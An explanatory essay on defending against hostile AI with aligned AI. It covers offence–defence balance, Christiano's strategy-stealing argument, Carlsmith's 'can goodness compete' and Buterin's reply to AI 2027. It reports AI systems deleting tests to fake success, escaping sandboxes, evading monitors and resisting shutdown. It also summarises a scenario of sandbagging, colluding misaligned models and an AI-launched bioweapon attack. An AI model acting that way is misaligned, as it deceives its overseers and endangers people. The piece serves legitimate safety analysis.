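# Using Aligned AI to Defend Against Hostile AI, and What Is Left for Humans to Do

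## The question and the terms it needs

Defence by aligned AI is a proposal to use AI systems that stay loyal to humans to limit the harm that dangerous AI systems could do. Its supporters expect some AI systems to threaten people sooner or later, because of faulty design or because of what their owners want. Bomey and Sabin (2026) reported in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* that industry executives and researchers now call more AI the surest answer to a run of security incidents involving AI.

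If the claim is true, one hostile system need not be a catastrophe, just as one burglar or computer virus is not. Some developers could make mistakes, and a few could be reckless, as long as others ran enough capable, aligned systems to contain the damage. If the claim is false, safety depends on nobody releasing a hostile system that can do irreversible harm. That is much harder to arrange, and it strengthens the case for restricting who may build or download powerful models.

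### Terms

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many actions in a row, such as running code or using websites. Besides listing flights to Lisbon, as a chatbot can, an agent can compare them, choose one and pay for it. Agents matter to both attackers and defenders because breaking into a computer network and protecting one each take a long series of small steps.

An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what the people it serves want, including when nobody is watching. If a programmer asks an agent to make software pass its tests, an aligned agent repairs the software, while a misaligned one might delete the tests and report success. Hostile AI means any AI system whose actions threaten people, whether or not anyone intended the threat. A hostile system outside all human control is a rogue AI. Defensive AI is an AI system that people use to prevent, detect, stop or repair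 harm from hostile AI. A spam filter is a simple example that raises no concern about alignment, but a defender that can plan, write code and act on other people's computers does.

The offence–defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount spent on attack. It differs from field to field. In software, according to PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, an attacker needs to find only one flaw while the defender has to find them all, and a repair may take months to reach every user. In biology, a virus copies itself, whereas people have to make and deliver a vaccine. Defenders may have the advantage against forged pictures and recordings, since digital signatures can prove where genuine ones came from. PauseAI campaigns against building more powerful AI, but these asymmetries are real whether or not one agrees with its conclusion.

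The alignment tax is the capability, speed or money that a developer gives up to make a system aligned. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A head start is the time during which defenders have a capability that attackers lack. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, proposed one in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. Under his proposal, AI laboratories would give the government unfinished versions of new models so that engineers could find and patch weak points in critical systems early.

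A rough inequality shows how these quantities interact. Let *A* be the resources behind an attack and *D* those behind the defence. Let *k* be the units of defence needed to cancel one unit of attack, and *t* the share of the defender's performance that the alignment tax takes away. The defence holds when

(1 − *t*) × *D* > *k* × *A*

With no tax and an even balance (*k* = 1), the defender only needs more resources than the attacker. Bostrom's hundredfold slowdown makes *t* equal to 0.99, so the defender needs more than a hundred times the attacker's resources. If an attack also takes a fifth of the resources needed to defend against it, the figure rises to five hundred. A head start helps by keeping *A* near zero for a while. The inequality doesn't predict outcomes by itself, partly because a defender cannot always cancel a real attack unit by unit, and a single released pathogen may be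 enough for an attack to succeed.

### Three kinds of hostile AI

A misaligned system may escape its developer and run on computers it is not authorised to use. The developer can no longer switch it off, and the police have nobody to arrest. The defending AI may also be compromised from the start. Bostrom pointed out that AIs built from the same template might all contain the same flaw, so a defending copy of the escaped model could fail in the same way at the same moment.

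In other cases the system works as designed and a person misuses it. In *The best way to counter bad artificial intelligence is using good AI*, Andrew Makridis (2024), a former chief operating officer of the CIA, worried that terrorists might use AI to design a pathogen and then order the DNA by post. He wanted governments to invest in AI that detects outbreaks early, and he cited an American intelligence programme, FELIX, whose AI can tell engineered organisms from natural ones. Older tools also work against a human culprit. A developer can train its model to refuse and can close the user's account, and the police can make an arrest. Refusals and closed accounts do nothing about a system that has already escaped. They do little about an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because users can strip out its safeguards.

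Finally, a rival state may run a system that obeys it perfectly. Such a system is aligned with its own government and hostile to everyone that government attacks, so calling a system "aligned" is incomplete without saying with whom. Because a state can have its own data centres and engineers, defenders may have a smaller advantage in computing power over it than over a criminal gang, or none. But governments can bargain with a state or threaten it, which they cannot count on doing with a rogue AI.

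### Where the idea comes from

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founding statement, reproduced in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The journalist Steven Levy asked the two co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether this might empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and that together they restrain the bad ones. He expected that, in the same way, "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors" (quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, 2015). Musk said the best defence against misuse was to put AI in as many hands as possible.

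That argument holds only if good users outnumber bad ones, which is plausible, and if their greater numbers protect people, which depends on the offence–defence balance. For example, a thousand careful laboratories cannot protect people from a single released plague unless they can detect and treat it faster than it spreads.

In February 2016, Yann LeCun, an AI scientist then at Facebook, suggested a different mechanism in a post that he marked as not really serious and that Muehlhauser (2016) preserved in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. If someone built a malevolent general AI, LeCun wrote, others could build a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. The hostile system would have to divide its resources between its own plans and its survival, while the narrow AI could use everything it had to attack. If the two had equal resources, as LeCun assumed, and the hostile system put half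 its computing power into its plans, the narrow AI would have twice as much for the fight. But a hostile system that acts first may have seized more resources by the time anyone launches a narrow AI against it. Instead of addressing this proposal, Muehlhauser disputed LeCun's assumption that only a malevolent AI would be dangerous. The usual concern, he replied, is a system that harms people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. A defender would have trouble recognising such harm as an attack.

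LeCun later made the claim in earnest. In January 2024 Perrigo, a reporter for TIME, asked him what would happen if a person built an AI with an urge to dominate. LeCun answered that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter, good AIs would take down the bad ones as police or armies do. He gave his reasons that March in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He expected AI to improve gradually and in many places at once, so no single system would get far ahead, and every advance would meet a countermeasure. Hostile AI that tried to manipulate people, he said, would reach only their AI assistants, which would discard its messages like spam.

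In the same conversation, LeCun conceded that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots and most agents, "are not controllable". He rested his hopes on a different design, which would choose its answers by optimising an explicit objective with rules such as obedience to humans built in. Most of the systems that companies now use for defence are language models, so by his own account the AI police of 2026 differ from the ones he had in mind.

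By 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun was emphasizing the danger of restricting AI more than the contest between good and bad systems. In a United Nations speech transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he called the risks of misuse widely overstated and likened limits on access to limits on the printing press. At VivaTech, he said that email had brought spam and scams and that people had fixed those too, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. The email comparison fits frequent attacks that each do little harm, because a filter can fail many times while its makers improve it, but it fits poorly where a single failure can do serious harm.

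Zuckerberg's essay is the most developed recent version. He argues that if one person had a superintelligence skilled in computer security, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, everyone's systems would become harder to attack. The police and the military would keep the upper hand by running the same models on more computing power. But he acknowledges that an AI that improved itself might learn to get a hundred times more intelligence from each unit of electricity. A system running on 2 per cent of the world's computing power would then outweigh the other 98 per cent by about two to one. His remedy is for several laboratories to reach this stage at about the same time and for most computing power to keep serving people's own goals. He doesn't explain how anyone would keep the laboratories progressing at the same pace.

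### The first objections

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied to OpenAI within a week of its launch. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who moves faster by not bothering. If Dr. Good publishes every result, Dr. Amoral can also start from Dr. Good's best work. Alexander thought OpenAI's plan was sensible if AI advanced slowly and stayed easy to control, but that if AI went from modest to overwhelming ability within weeks, there would be no time for a balance to form. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, accepted much of this in an email quoted in Willison (2024). He wrote that if safe AI turned out to be harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help the unscrupulous, and that it would make sense to become less open as the technology matured.

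Bostrom's 2016 paper put the objections in academic form. It separates the control problem, which is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get the people who command such AI to use it for the common good. Spreading AI widely addresses the political problem by stopping a small group from seizing everything, which Bostrom counted as a possible benefit. He found it "quite problematic" as an answer to the control problem, because having many AIs does not guarantee that any of them will serve humans. He noted that the existence of many competing humans did little for the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them.

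Openness could even make control harder. Laboratories that share code build similar systems, which are more likely to share a flaw. Close competition also discourages caution. If installing a control mechanism takes six months after the AI is otherwise finished, a laboratory with rivals close behind may lose its lead by stopping to install it. And if some technology favours attack, each additional independent actor raises the chance that someone uses it to cause harm. For example, a destructive microbe might be cheap for anyone to engineer but too expensive for anyone to stop. Bostrom called his analysis tentative and judged the net effect of having many AIs unclear.

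The replies to Zuckerberg ten years later followed similar lines. Platformer objected that he had turned safety into a question of who holds power and ignored whether anyone can control the systems at all. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, compared the plan to the American argument that a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. He doubted that billions of armed players would find a stable balance, and expected serious damage on the way to one. He also noted that Zuckerberg treats biological weapons separately, with controls on physical materials, and concluded that the strategy must be unreliable against cyberattacks too. That conclusion is too quick, because software makers can send a repair to every user and no one can do the same for human bodies. A defence that fails against biological weapons may well work against cyberattacks.

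### What a working defence requires

An AI used to stop hostile AI must itself be loyal. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* lists reliable alignment as the first requirement and says that nobody yet knows how to achieve it. Zuckerberg argues that people will not hand their affairs to agents they distrust, so developers will have solved alignment by the time billions of people use and scrutinise such agents. Everyday use is good evidence of how a system handles everyday tasks, but much weaker evidence of how it behaves when it has unusual power and no one can check its work.

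The defender must also be, and remain, strong enough for the task. This is the inequality above, and both the alignment tax and the offence–defence balance can affect whether it holds. AISafety.info warns that a group of defensive AIs strong enough to stop every rival might itself hold power that nobody could contest.

Finally, someone must deploy the defender and permit it to act in time. Even a flawless tool can't protect a hospital that hasn't installed it, and Bomey and Sabin found security teams already overwhelmed by the choice of what to buy. Rules meant to stop attackers can also restrict defenders. The defence works only if all of these conditions hold, so its chance of success is lower than the chance of any one condition holding. If each had an 80 per cent chance, independently of the others, the defence would work about half the time.

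In late 2026, AI agents already write and run software, search it for flaws, and can exploit or repair the flaws they find. Even LeCun, a sceptic about language models, grants that they are superhuman at some coding. Bomey and Sabin reported in September that researchers were investigating tens of thousands of problematic incidents, where the public had known of dozens. Models had tried to bypass their guardrails (the filters and trained refusals that block dangerous requests), escape sealed test environments and evade the programs monitoring them. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its staff used a Chinese model to investigate after the guardrails of American ones hindered their work. Companies also use AI to detect intrusions, rehearse attacks on their own systems and patch them, because hackers and rogue agents move faster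 than human teams can respond. The chipmaker Nvidia has released a platform for monitoring agents and, if necessary, quarantining them.

Proposals and real defences of this sort differ in almost every detail, but four questions can be put to each of them:

1. Is the defender loyal, and to whom? It might serve its user, its developer, a government or people in general, and these can want different things.
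2. What advantage does it rely on? Candidates include more computing power, a better model, a head start, or a field in which defence is cheaper than attack.
3. Does competition wear that advantage away? Rivals copy models, and pressure to keep up can push developers to cut the safeguards that made the defender loyal.
4. What do humans still do? They may approve each action, or only watch and step in when something goes wrong, and a defence could succeed while leading to human obsolescence, a state in which people who keep decisions for themselves cannot compete with those who hand them to AI.

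## The strategy-stealing argument: does holding most of the resources suffice?

A defender might hope to win by size alone. If people and the AI systems loyal to them hold nearly all the world's money, computers and land, a hostile AI with the remainder looks like a small problem. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, set out what would have to be true for the larger side to keep its lead. Suppose that humans with aligned AI control 99 per cent of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. The argument then runs:

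1. Divide the human side into 99 groups with 1 per cent of the resources each, so that each group is the size of the unaligned AI.
2. Assume that each group can gain influence as effectively as the unaligned AI can.
3. The world now has 100 equally placed players. By symmetry, each can expect 1 per cent of later influence.
4. Together, the 99 human groups can expect 99 per cent.

"Expect" here means an average over possible outcomes. If the contest ended with one player taking everything, the humans would have a 99 per cent chance of keeping the whole future and a 1 per cent chance of losing it.

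Step 2, the strategy-stealing assumption, is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a human group of similar size has a comparable strategy that would win the group a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and power that people can later use for almost any goal. Humans need this flexibility because, unlike an AI that wants only paperclips (the field's stock example of a pointless goal), they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

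Christiano found the assumption most plausible for ordinary resource gathering. If an unaligned AI makes money by trading stocks, an aligned AI can trade the same way and pay the profits into a different account. Some strategies work only for the larger side. A majority can copy a minority's policy of preferring to deal with people who share its values, but a minority gains little by copying that policy from a majority, because few people share the minority's values. He also thought the contest was mostly over shares of a fixed total, because most of the resources are distant stars. Decisions made now change when anyone reaches those stars by decades, while the stars change over billions of years.

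### The theorem behind the argument

Jessica Taylor had already proved the mathematical result in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, players divide a fixed total, which is set at 1. Each of *n* players chooses an action, and the rules then give player *i* a share *s*ᵢ. No share is negative, and

*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ = 1

One player can therefore gain only what the others lose. The game is symmetric if swapping two players along with their actions just swaps their shares, so no position gives a player an advantage. The shares may also depend on a fact *x* about the world that the players don't know.

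Taylor showed that a coalition can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, whatever *x* turns out to be, if it contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players and knows how everyone else chooses their actions. Here *k* is any whole number above 1. Her proof treats all the other players as a single rival group. The coalition splits into *k* − 1 teams of the rival's size, and any players left over do as they like. Each team then picks its actions independently, with the same probabilities as the rival. By symmetry, every team has the same expected share as the rival. These *k* equal shares can't add up to more than 1, so the rival expects at most 1/*k* and the coalition expects the rest. Setting *k* to 100 gives Christiano's 99 per cent.

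Smaller majorities are less secure. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that nobody can improve on her bound, because a majority can lose a symmetric game. Suppose five people each choose red or blue, and each person in the larger group pays a dollar to each person in the smaller one. Two partners agree to choose different colours. If the other three split two to one, the partner in the smaller group collects three dollars and the other partner pays two. If the other three all choose the same colour, one partner collects four dollars and the other pays one. The pair profits either way, so the other three lose money as a group even though they are 60 per cent of the players. They can form one copy of the pair, but one person is left over, whereas a side with 99 per cent divides exactly into copies of a rival with 1 per cent.

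The theorem has two conditions that real defenders may not meet. First, the coalition has to know something about its rival's strategy, and Taylor noted that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the other way round. Second, the players must be in equivalent positions, but in reality the best way to gain resources depends on where one starts. For example, a rogue AI hidden in a rented data centre and a hospital trying to protect its records can't usefully make the same moves. Taylor therefore suggested treating an "action" as a method for turning one's own situation into resources, but she left open how anyone could infer such a method from another agent's behaviour.

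### Copying a move and having one as good

The name comes from a proof in game theory. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a cross anywhere and then follow that same strategy as if playing second, since an extra cross never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof works even if neither player knows what good play looks like.

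Christiano made a similar claim about what is possible. In the comments on his essay, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his alignment proposals, worried that an unaligned AI might follow a long-term plan too obscure for the defenders to observe or understand. Christiano replied that the aligned AI would not need to watch its opponent, because it would run the same kind of search that produced the opponent's plan, but to benefit its own users. Dai suggested "strategy matching" as a clearer name than "strategy stealing".

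This reply means the defenders need spying less, since they no longer have to learn the enemy's plan. But they depend more on alignment, because their AI must plan as well for its users as the hostile AI plans for itself.

### Where the symmetry fails

Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and he considered lagging alignment the most important. If developers can build very capable AI but can't align it, building it is a good strategy for filling the universe with paperclips but a bad one for anyone with other goals. A partial lag is easier to survive. Suppose that influence is proportional to resources multiplied by efficiency. If the alignment tax reduces the humans' efficiency by a tenth, their 99 units count as 89.1 against the AI's 1, and they still have 98.9 per cent of the influence. With Bostrom's hundredfold slowdown, their 99 units count as 0.99, so the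 two sides have almost equal influence.

Undetected misalignment would be worse, because it would put hostile systems inside the 99 per cent. Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay in its comments, thought people who had solved alignment, held 99 per cent of resources and weren't fighting one another would probably keep their share. He was less sure how they would get into that position. In the futures he usually worried about, people fail to solve alignment and deploy the systems anyway, and he expected unaligned AI to end up with most of the resources. The argument is therefore of little use to someone who doubts that most powerful AI will be loyal.

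Threats also break the symmetry, because a war or an engineered plague can shrink the total that the players are dividing. Christiano imagined a minority with 1 per cent of the resources that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't copy this threat because it wants the world to survive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that blackmail is not credible from a group that values the many human lives it threatens to end, including its own.

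The threat need not be very credible to work. Suppose the minority has probability *q* of carrying out its threat if the majority refuses. By refusing, the majority keeps (1 − *q*) × 99 per cent of all resources on average. If the minority demands half of everything, giving in leaves the majority with 50 per cent, which is better only when *q* is above about 49 per cent. If the minority demands a tenth, giving in leaves 90 per cent, which is better once *q* passes about 9 per cent. Giving in will attract further demands, so the majority has reason to commit to refusing, or to keep the minority from getting such a weapon. Christiano had no firm view of how serious this problem was.

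A rogue AI that stays hidden can defeat a majority whose AI plans just as well. Suppose that the rogue has 1 per cent of the resources and can hide, prepare and kill most people in a single strike. The equivalent human strategy is to destroy the rogue first. Humans could easily do this with the other 99 per cent, but only if they knew that the rogue existed and where it was running. The rogue knows where the humans are, so the two sides are not in equivalent positions, and better planning by the human side doesn't change that unless it also finds the rogue. In the terms of the opening section, attack here takes far fewer resources than defence, and the 99:1 argument applies only if the defenders can survive the first strike.

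Having to keep people alive is another disadvantage. Christiano noted that a hostile AI could threaten people with a plague or wreck the ecosystems that feed them, though it needs neither health nor food itself. It would need electricity, chips and cooling, which he allowed might be as vulnerable as farmland. But an aligned AI has a particular reason to protect living people, because only they can tell it what they want. In the extreme, it could put some of them in cold storage and revive them later, which he thought workable but very unwelcome and almost certainly unnecessary.

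An attacker could also manipulate people rather than kill them. If an AI is built to do "whatever Paul wants", whoever manipulates Paul controls the AI. Christiano's remedy is for people to stop talking to others except under tightly controlled conditions, though he expected many to find this too great a sacrifice. Manipulation might also favour some goals over others. If it is easier to persuade people of a simple ideology such as "maximise the complexity of the universe" than of ordinary human values, its supporters can add to their numbers by persuasion in a way their opponents can't.

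The 99 groups might also fail to unite, since they are rivals of one another as well as of the AI. Unaligned systems with simple goals could write down an exact compromise and merge their efforts, which is harder for people who haven't decided what they want. Christiano suggested that human groups could pool resources and divide the proceeds equally, vote on certain uses, or hold a lottery for control, and he didn't expect coordination to be a large problem. That seems optimistic, because each arrangement requires participants to trust one another to honour the result, and states have often failed to reach simpler agreements.

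Christiano concluded that the assumption is not strictly true but is close enough to act on, and that its failures should be treated as a list of problems to solve. He added that a real majority can also stop a minority from doing something harmful, an option the argument leaves out. His readers were less convinced. When 23 of them later estimated the probability that the approximation is good enough, their answers ranged from 5 to 75 per cent, with a median of 28. They were volunteers on a specialist forum, so the poll only records the opinions of people who had thought about the question.

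### Can an obedient AI plan far ahead?

Dai's main objection was that the AI Christiano hoped to build would repeat its users' mistakes, while an unaligned rival would plan decades ahead with superhuman skill. Christiano wanted his AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or switch it off, and he had described it as serving its users' short-term preferences. Users may not realise that some technology, location or reputation will matter in twenty years, and an AI that defers to them would overlook it too. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. You may know that your opponent is taking the better squares, but you can only respond by letting your own program choose every move.

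Christiano answered that he had broader preferences in mind. A user's short-term preference would be something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than "start a car company". The AI could then make elaborate plans, as long as the user stayed in control of the results. If the user would agree that an opponent is collecting more useful resources, an AI that understands the user will start collecting them too.

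Dai thought this reply used one phrase in two senses. Christiano's earlier writings gave examples such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday, which sound safe because the user can check them. An AI that acquires influence is competitive, but few users could check how it does so. Christiano said that the earlier examples described steps in training, and that by "preferences" he meant what users would want after reflecting. Dai then warned that an AI might resist its user's attempt to switch it off if it concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that developers may want to enforce corrigibility in every case, as a precaution.

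Christiano's reply shows that an AI can plan for the long term and still obey its users. A company's owner can tell a manager to build up reserves without understanding every contract, and can still dismiss the manager. But the reply doesn't show that the owner would notice a bad manager in time. If the AI's planning is superhuman, users would need other AI systems to help them judge its strategies, and those systems would have to be loyal too. Dai's objection therefore still leaves the defenders with a choice. They can insist on understanding each step, which rules out strategies they don't understand, or they can approve only the goals and limits, which makes them depend more on the AI being aligned.

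### What a difference in growth does

Most of the disadvantages above could be either a one-time loss or a continuing one. In Christiano's example of a one-time loss, the unaligned AI devotes everything to long-run influence, while humans devote only a tenth of what they have because they also want to enjoy life now. The AI might then end up with about 10 per cent of the influence instead of 1 per cent. He noted that a majority could recover some of this loss by taxing those who save.

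A steady drag is more dangerous, as a third illustration shows. Let both sides' resources grow exponentially, with the unaligned side's annual growth rate higher by *d*. After *T* years, the ratio of human to unaligned resources is

99 × *e*^(−*dT*)

The two sides are equal when this ratio reaches 1, which takes ln(99)/*d* years, or about 4.6/*d*. The table also gives the result for a human side that starts with 99.9 per cent.

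| Extra annual growth of the unaligned side (*d*) | Years until 50:50, starting from 99 per cent | Years until 50:50, starting from 99.9 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 460 | 691 |
| 0.05 | 92 | 138 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 14 |

Cutting the hostile side's initial resources tenfold lengthens the time to the crossing by only half, while halving the difference in growth doubles it. Defenders with a large majority therefore gain more from keeping pace with the hostile side's growth than from enlarging their majority. After the crossing, the decline continues at the same rate. With *d* at 0.5, the humans' share of resources falls from 99 per cent to 1 per cent in about 18 years.

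The calculation assumes a constant gap and no interference. But a majority that sees a rival growing can tax it, cut off its supply of chips or attack it. Ninety-two years is plenty of time to organise that, but nine years may not be, especially if the rival conceals part of its growth.

One side could grow faster than the other by taking risks that the other refuses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that when safety measures slow growth, the most reckless companies and countries grow fastest, and more careful ones may then lower their standards to keep up. AI systems may face similar selection. In a model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), the fastest-growing type of AI takes over the population once human control ends. The reasoning in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) implies that variants that keep more resources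 for themselves spread unless people reliably penalise them.

### Values that get in the way of winning

Solving alignment might not remove the competitive disadvantage. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this case in *Can goodness compete?*, a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025. He assumed that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive with AI, but argued that human values could still prevail because AI could do all the work on behalf of human aims, much as a security guard works on behalf of the values of the parent who hires him. Carlsmith asked whether those aims would themselves be a handicap, even for someone whose AI pursued them perfectly.

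His most extreme example was a "locust-like" value system, whose holders want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning an entire galaxy lets a civilisation reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Locusts would burn it, but people who want to live in the galaxy would refuse, and so would even an AI that wants to turn it into paperclips. If speed decides who gets the next galaxy, the locusts win, and the others can copy their strategy only by burning the galaxies they wanted to use.

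Carlsmith distinguished this from an ordinary arms race. Two countries that each build 10,000 missiles would both be happier with 100, so both gain from an enforceable treaty. Locusts have no such reason to sign, because they like the race itself. Milder handicaps could come from refusing to lie or cheat, avoiding strategies that cause suffering, or stopping to think about whether a strategy is right.

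The locust case depends on assumptions that may be false. Carlsmith acknowledged that he could choose the rival most damaging to the strategy-stealing assumption, and the real competitors may be nothing like it. Locusts also gain much less if whoever reaches a resource first can hold it with little effort. Many people he talked to were confident that war in space would favour the defender in this way, and their confidence surprised him. A locust world might also still have some value, because its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious.

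He still thought that the best futures would probably require limits on competition, such as a ban on creating agents with locust-like values or restrictions on military build-up and space settlement. Somebody would have to enforce these limits everywhere and for a very long time, and an authority with that much power could become tyrannical or stop society from learning. Aligned AI could help enforce the limits, but people would have to decide how much control they could tolerate and over whom.

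### Letting AI compete while people decide

Christiano proposed a way to protect that kind of decision in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021). By deliberation he meant thinking about what we want, learning from one another and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Competition interferes with deliberation because people in a hard contest tend to adopt whatever beliefs and tools help them win. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing until they have worked out what they want. But they would have to halt economic development as well as fighting, since either could give one of them an advantage later.

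With aligned AI, Alice and Bob could separate competing from deciding what they want. Each one's AI would earn money, defend its owner and accumulate flexible influence, while Alice and Bob thought and talked at a human pace. Once they knew what they wanted, they would tell their AIs how to use the money and influence. Eventually their own efforts would add so little to the competition that they could leave it entirely. Christiano imagined people continuing to live recognisable lives for a long time, raising children and changing themselves slowly. Humans would still decide what the AIs' work was ultimately for, though they would not supervise it day to day.

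The separation fails if the AI isn't loyal, because the systems that compete best would then pursue their own goals, and human deliberation would have no effect on the outcome. It could also fail if every system follows its instructions but people who have delegated the economy and the state gradually lose the power to give instructions that matter.

Persuasion is harder to exclude, because people who deliberate together have to influence one another. Bob can mislead Alice while appearing to reason with her, and each has a motive to become smarter before the other does, so they are competing again even as they deliberate. They could deliberate apart for a long time, but then they would learn less from each other and might return as enemies. Christiano did not expect anyone to separate deliberation from competition completely.

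Knowing who is ahead can also make agreement harder. Before Alice and Bob know who will win, both have reason to promise that the winner will treat the loser well. If their systems compete at full speed while they talk slowly, one of them may become far more powerful before they reach an agreement, and would then have less reason to make that promise. Christiano suggested that they quickly make a minimal agreement to avoid learning who is ahead until they have settled the rest.

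The separation would also remove some benefits of competition. A community that reasons badly now tends to lose ground to others, but if capable AI protected it, it could keep its errors and its wealth indefinitely. Participants in the discussion of the essay debated how common this would be. The optimistic view is that a few groups go wrong and competition usefully weeds them out, while the pessimistic view is that nearly every group eventually goes wrong and progress depends on competitive pressure. One participant saw little evidence that lasting decline of this sort is widespread. However, history is a weak test, since no society has yet lived for centuries with secure property, plenty for everyone and no rivals to fear.

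## Buterin against the AI 2027 scenario: can defensive technology keep up?

A majority that grows as fast as its rival can still lose everything to one well-prepared strike. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make such strikes fail. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) responded to a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen called for renewed enthusiasm about technology. Buterin shared that enthusiasm except about superintelligent AI, which he thought might destroy or permanently disempower humanity. He called his alternative d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

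As Buterin (2025) restated the idea in *d/acc*, people should prioritize speeding up technologies for defense over those for harm. They should also favor technologies that distribute power rather than those that let a small elite decide for everyone. Buterin compared the result to democratic Switzerland rather than to feudal lords and their castles, and it would not require a single, all-powerful guardian.

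The programme covers four areas. In biology, ultraviolet lamps and air filters can clean the air in a room even if nobody knows which germs are in it. In computing, zero-knowledge proofs let people prove a statement without revealing the facts behind it. For example, someone could prove they are over 18 without handing over a date of birth that hackers might later steal. For information, Buterin cites Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X write and rate corrections to misleading posts. Physical defence includes protection against drones, which he would like local authorities to run.

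ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article* (2025) reported that, besides these defences, Buterin proposed legal liability for those who develop, deploy and use AI, and a "soft pause" built into industrial hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent.

### How the hostile AI wins in AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published AI 2027, a detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. Its best model, Agent-4, develops goals of its own and sabotages the research that might expose them. A weaker model, Agent-3, notices that copies of Agent-4 do better at some alignment tasks when their workings contain random noise, as if they had been trying to do badly. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two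 months behind. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings.

In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 and becomes a trusted adviser to the government. DeepCent's model, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned, with somewhat different goals. It recognises what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other against the humans. Each gains factories and robots by persuading its own side that the other country is building terrifying weapons. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 carries out a compromise between the two AIs, although people expect it to serve both countries. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons, waits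 until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the survivors.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain returns to a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, then builds up to an aligned superintelligence, Safer-4. The American government has merged the country's leading projects, which gives OpenBrain five times DeepCent's computing power. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it does not care about China and asks what Safer-4 will offer. Because the American side is stronger, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more of those resources. A public treaty conceals this bargain, and a shared successor, again named Consensus-1, enforces both the treaty and the bargain. Safer-4 reports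 the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells its masters only about the treaty.

In one ending of AI 2027, an aligned AI, Safer-4, contains a hostile one by being stronger and giving it something in return for cooperation. But Safer-4 serves a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, who could use it to keep power indefinitely. AI 2027 presents this ending as a forecast and doesn't recommend it.

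### Buterin's charge

Buterin expects superhuman AI to take longer than the scenario predicts, but he set that disagreement aside in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objected that in the scenario the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Yet even in the race ending, scientists have cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

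Buterin estimated that better air quality might cut the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, tests that immediately detect infection by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, they would cut it by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so this reduction would bring that number down to 1 or less, too few for an outbreak to grow.

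The margin is thin, however, because Buterin's own range for the reduction is tenfold to twentyfold, and measles could still spread after a tenfold reduction. Testing also has to detect a new pathogen that causes no symptoms, so he wants environmental sensors that can read unfamiliar genetic sequences. If those sensors failed, the reduction would be only sixfold. He left out mosquito-sized killer drones and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules), but he doubted that either could give the AI the sudden, clean victory in the scenario. He didn't promise that humans would win cleanly either, but a high chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to discourage an AI that already held a powerful position.

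All this depends on three conditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every country's defences at once. And it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences.

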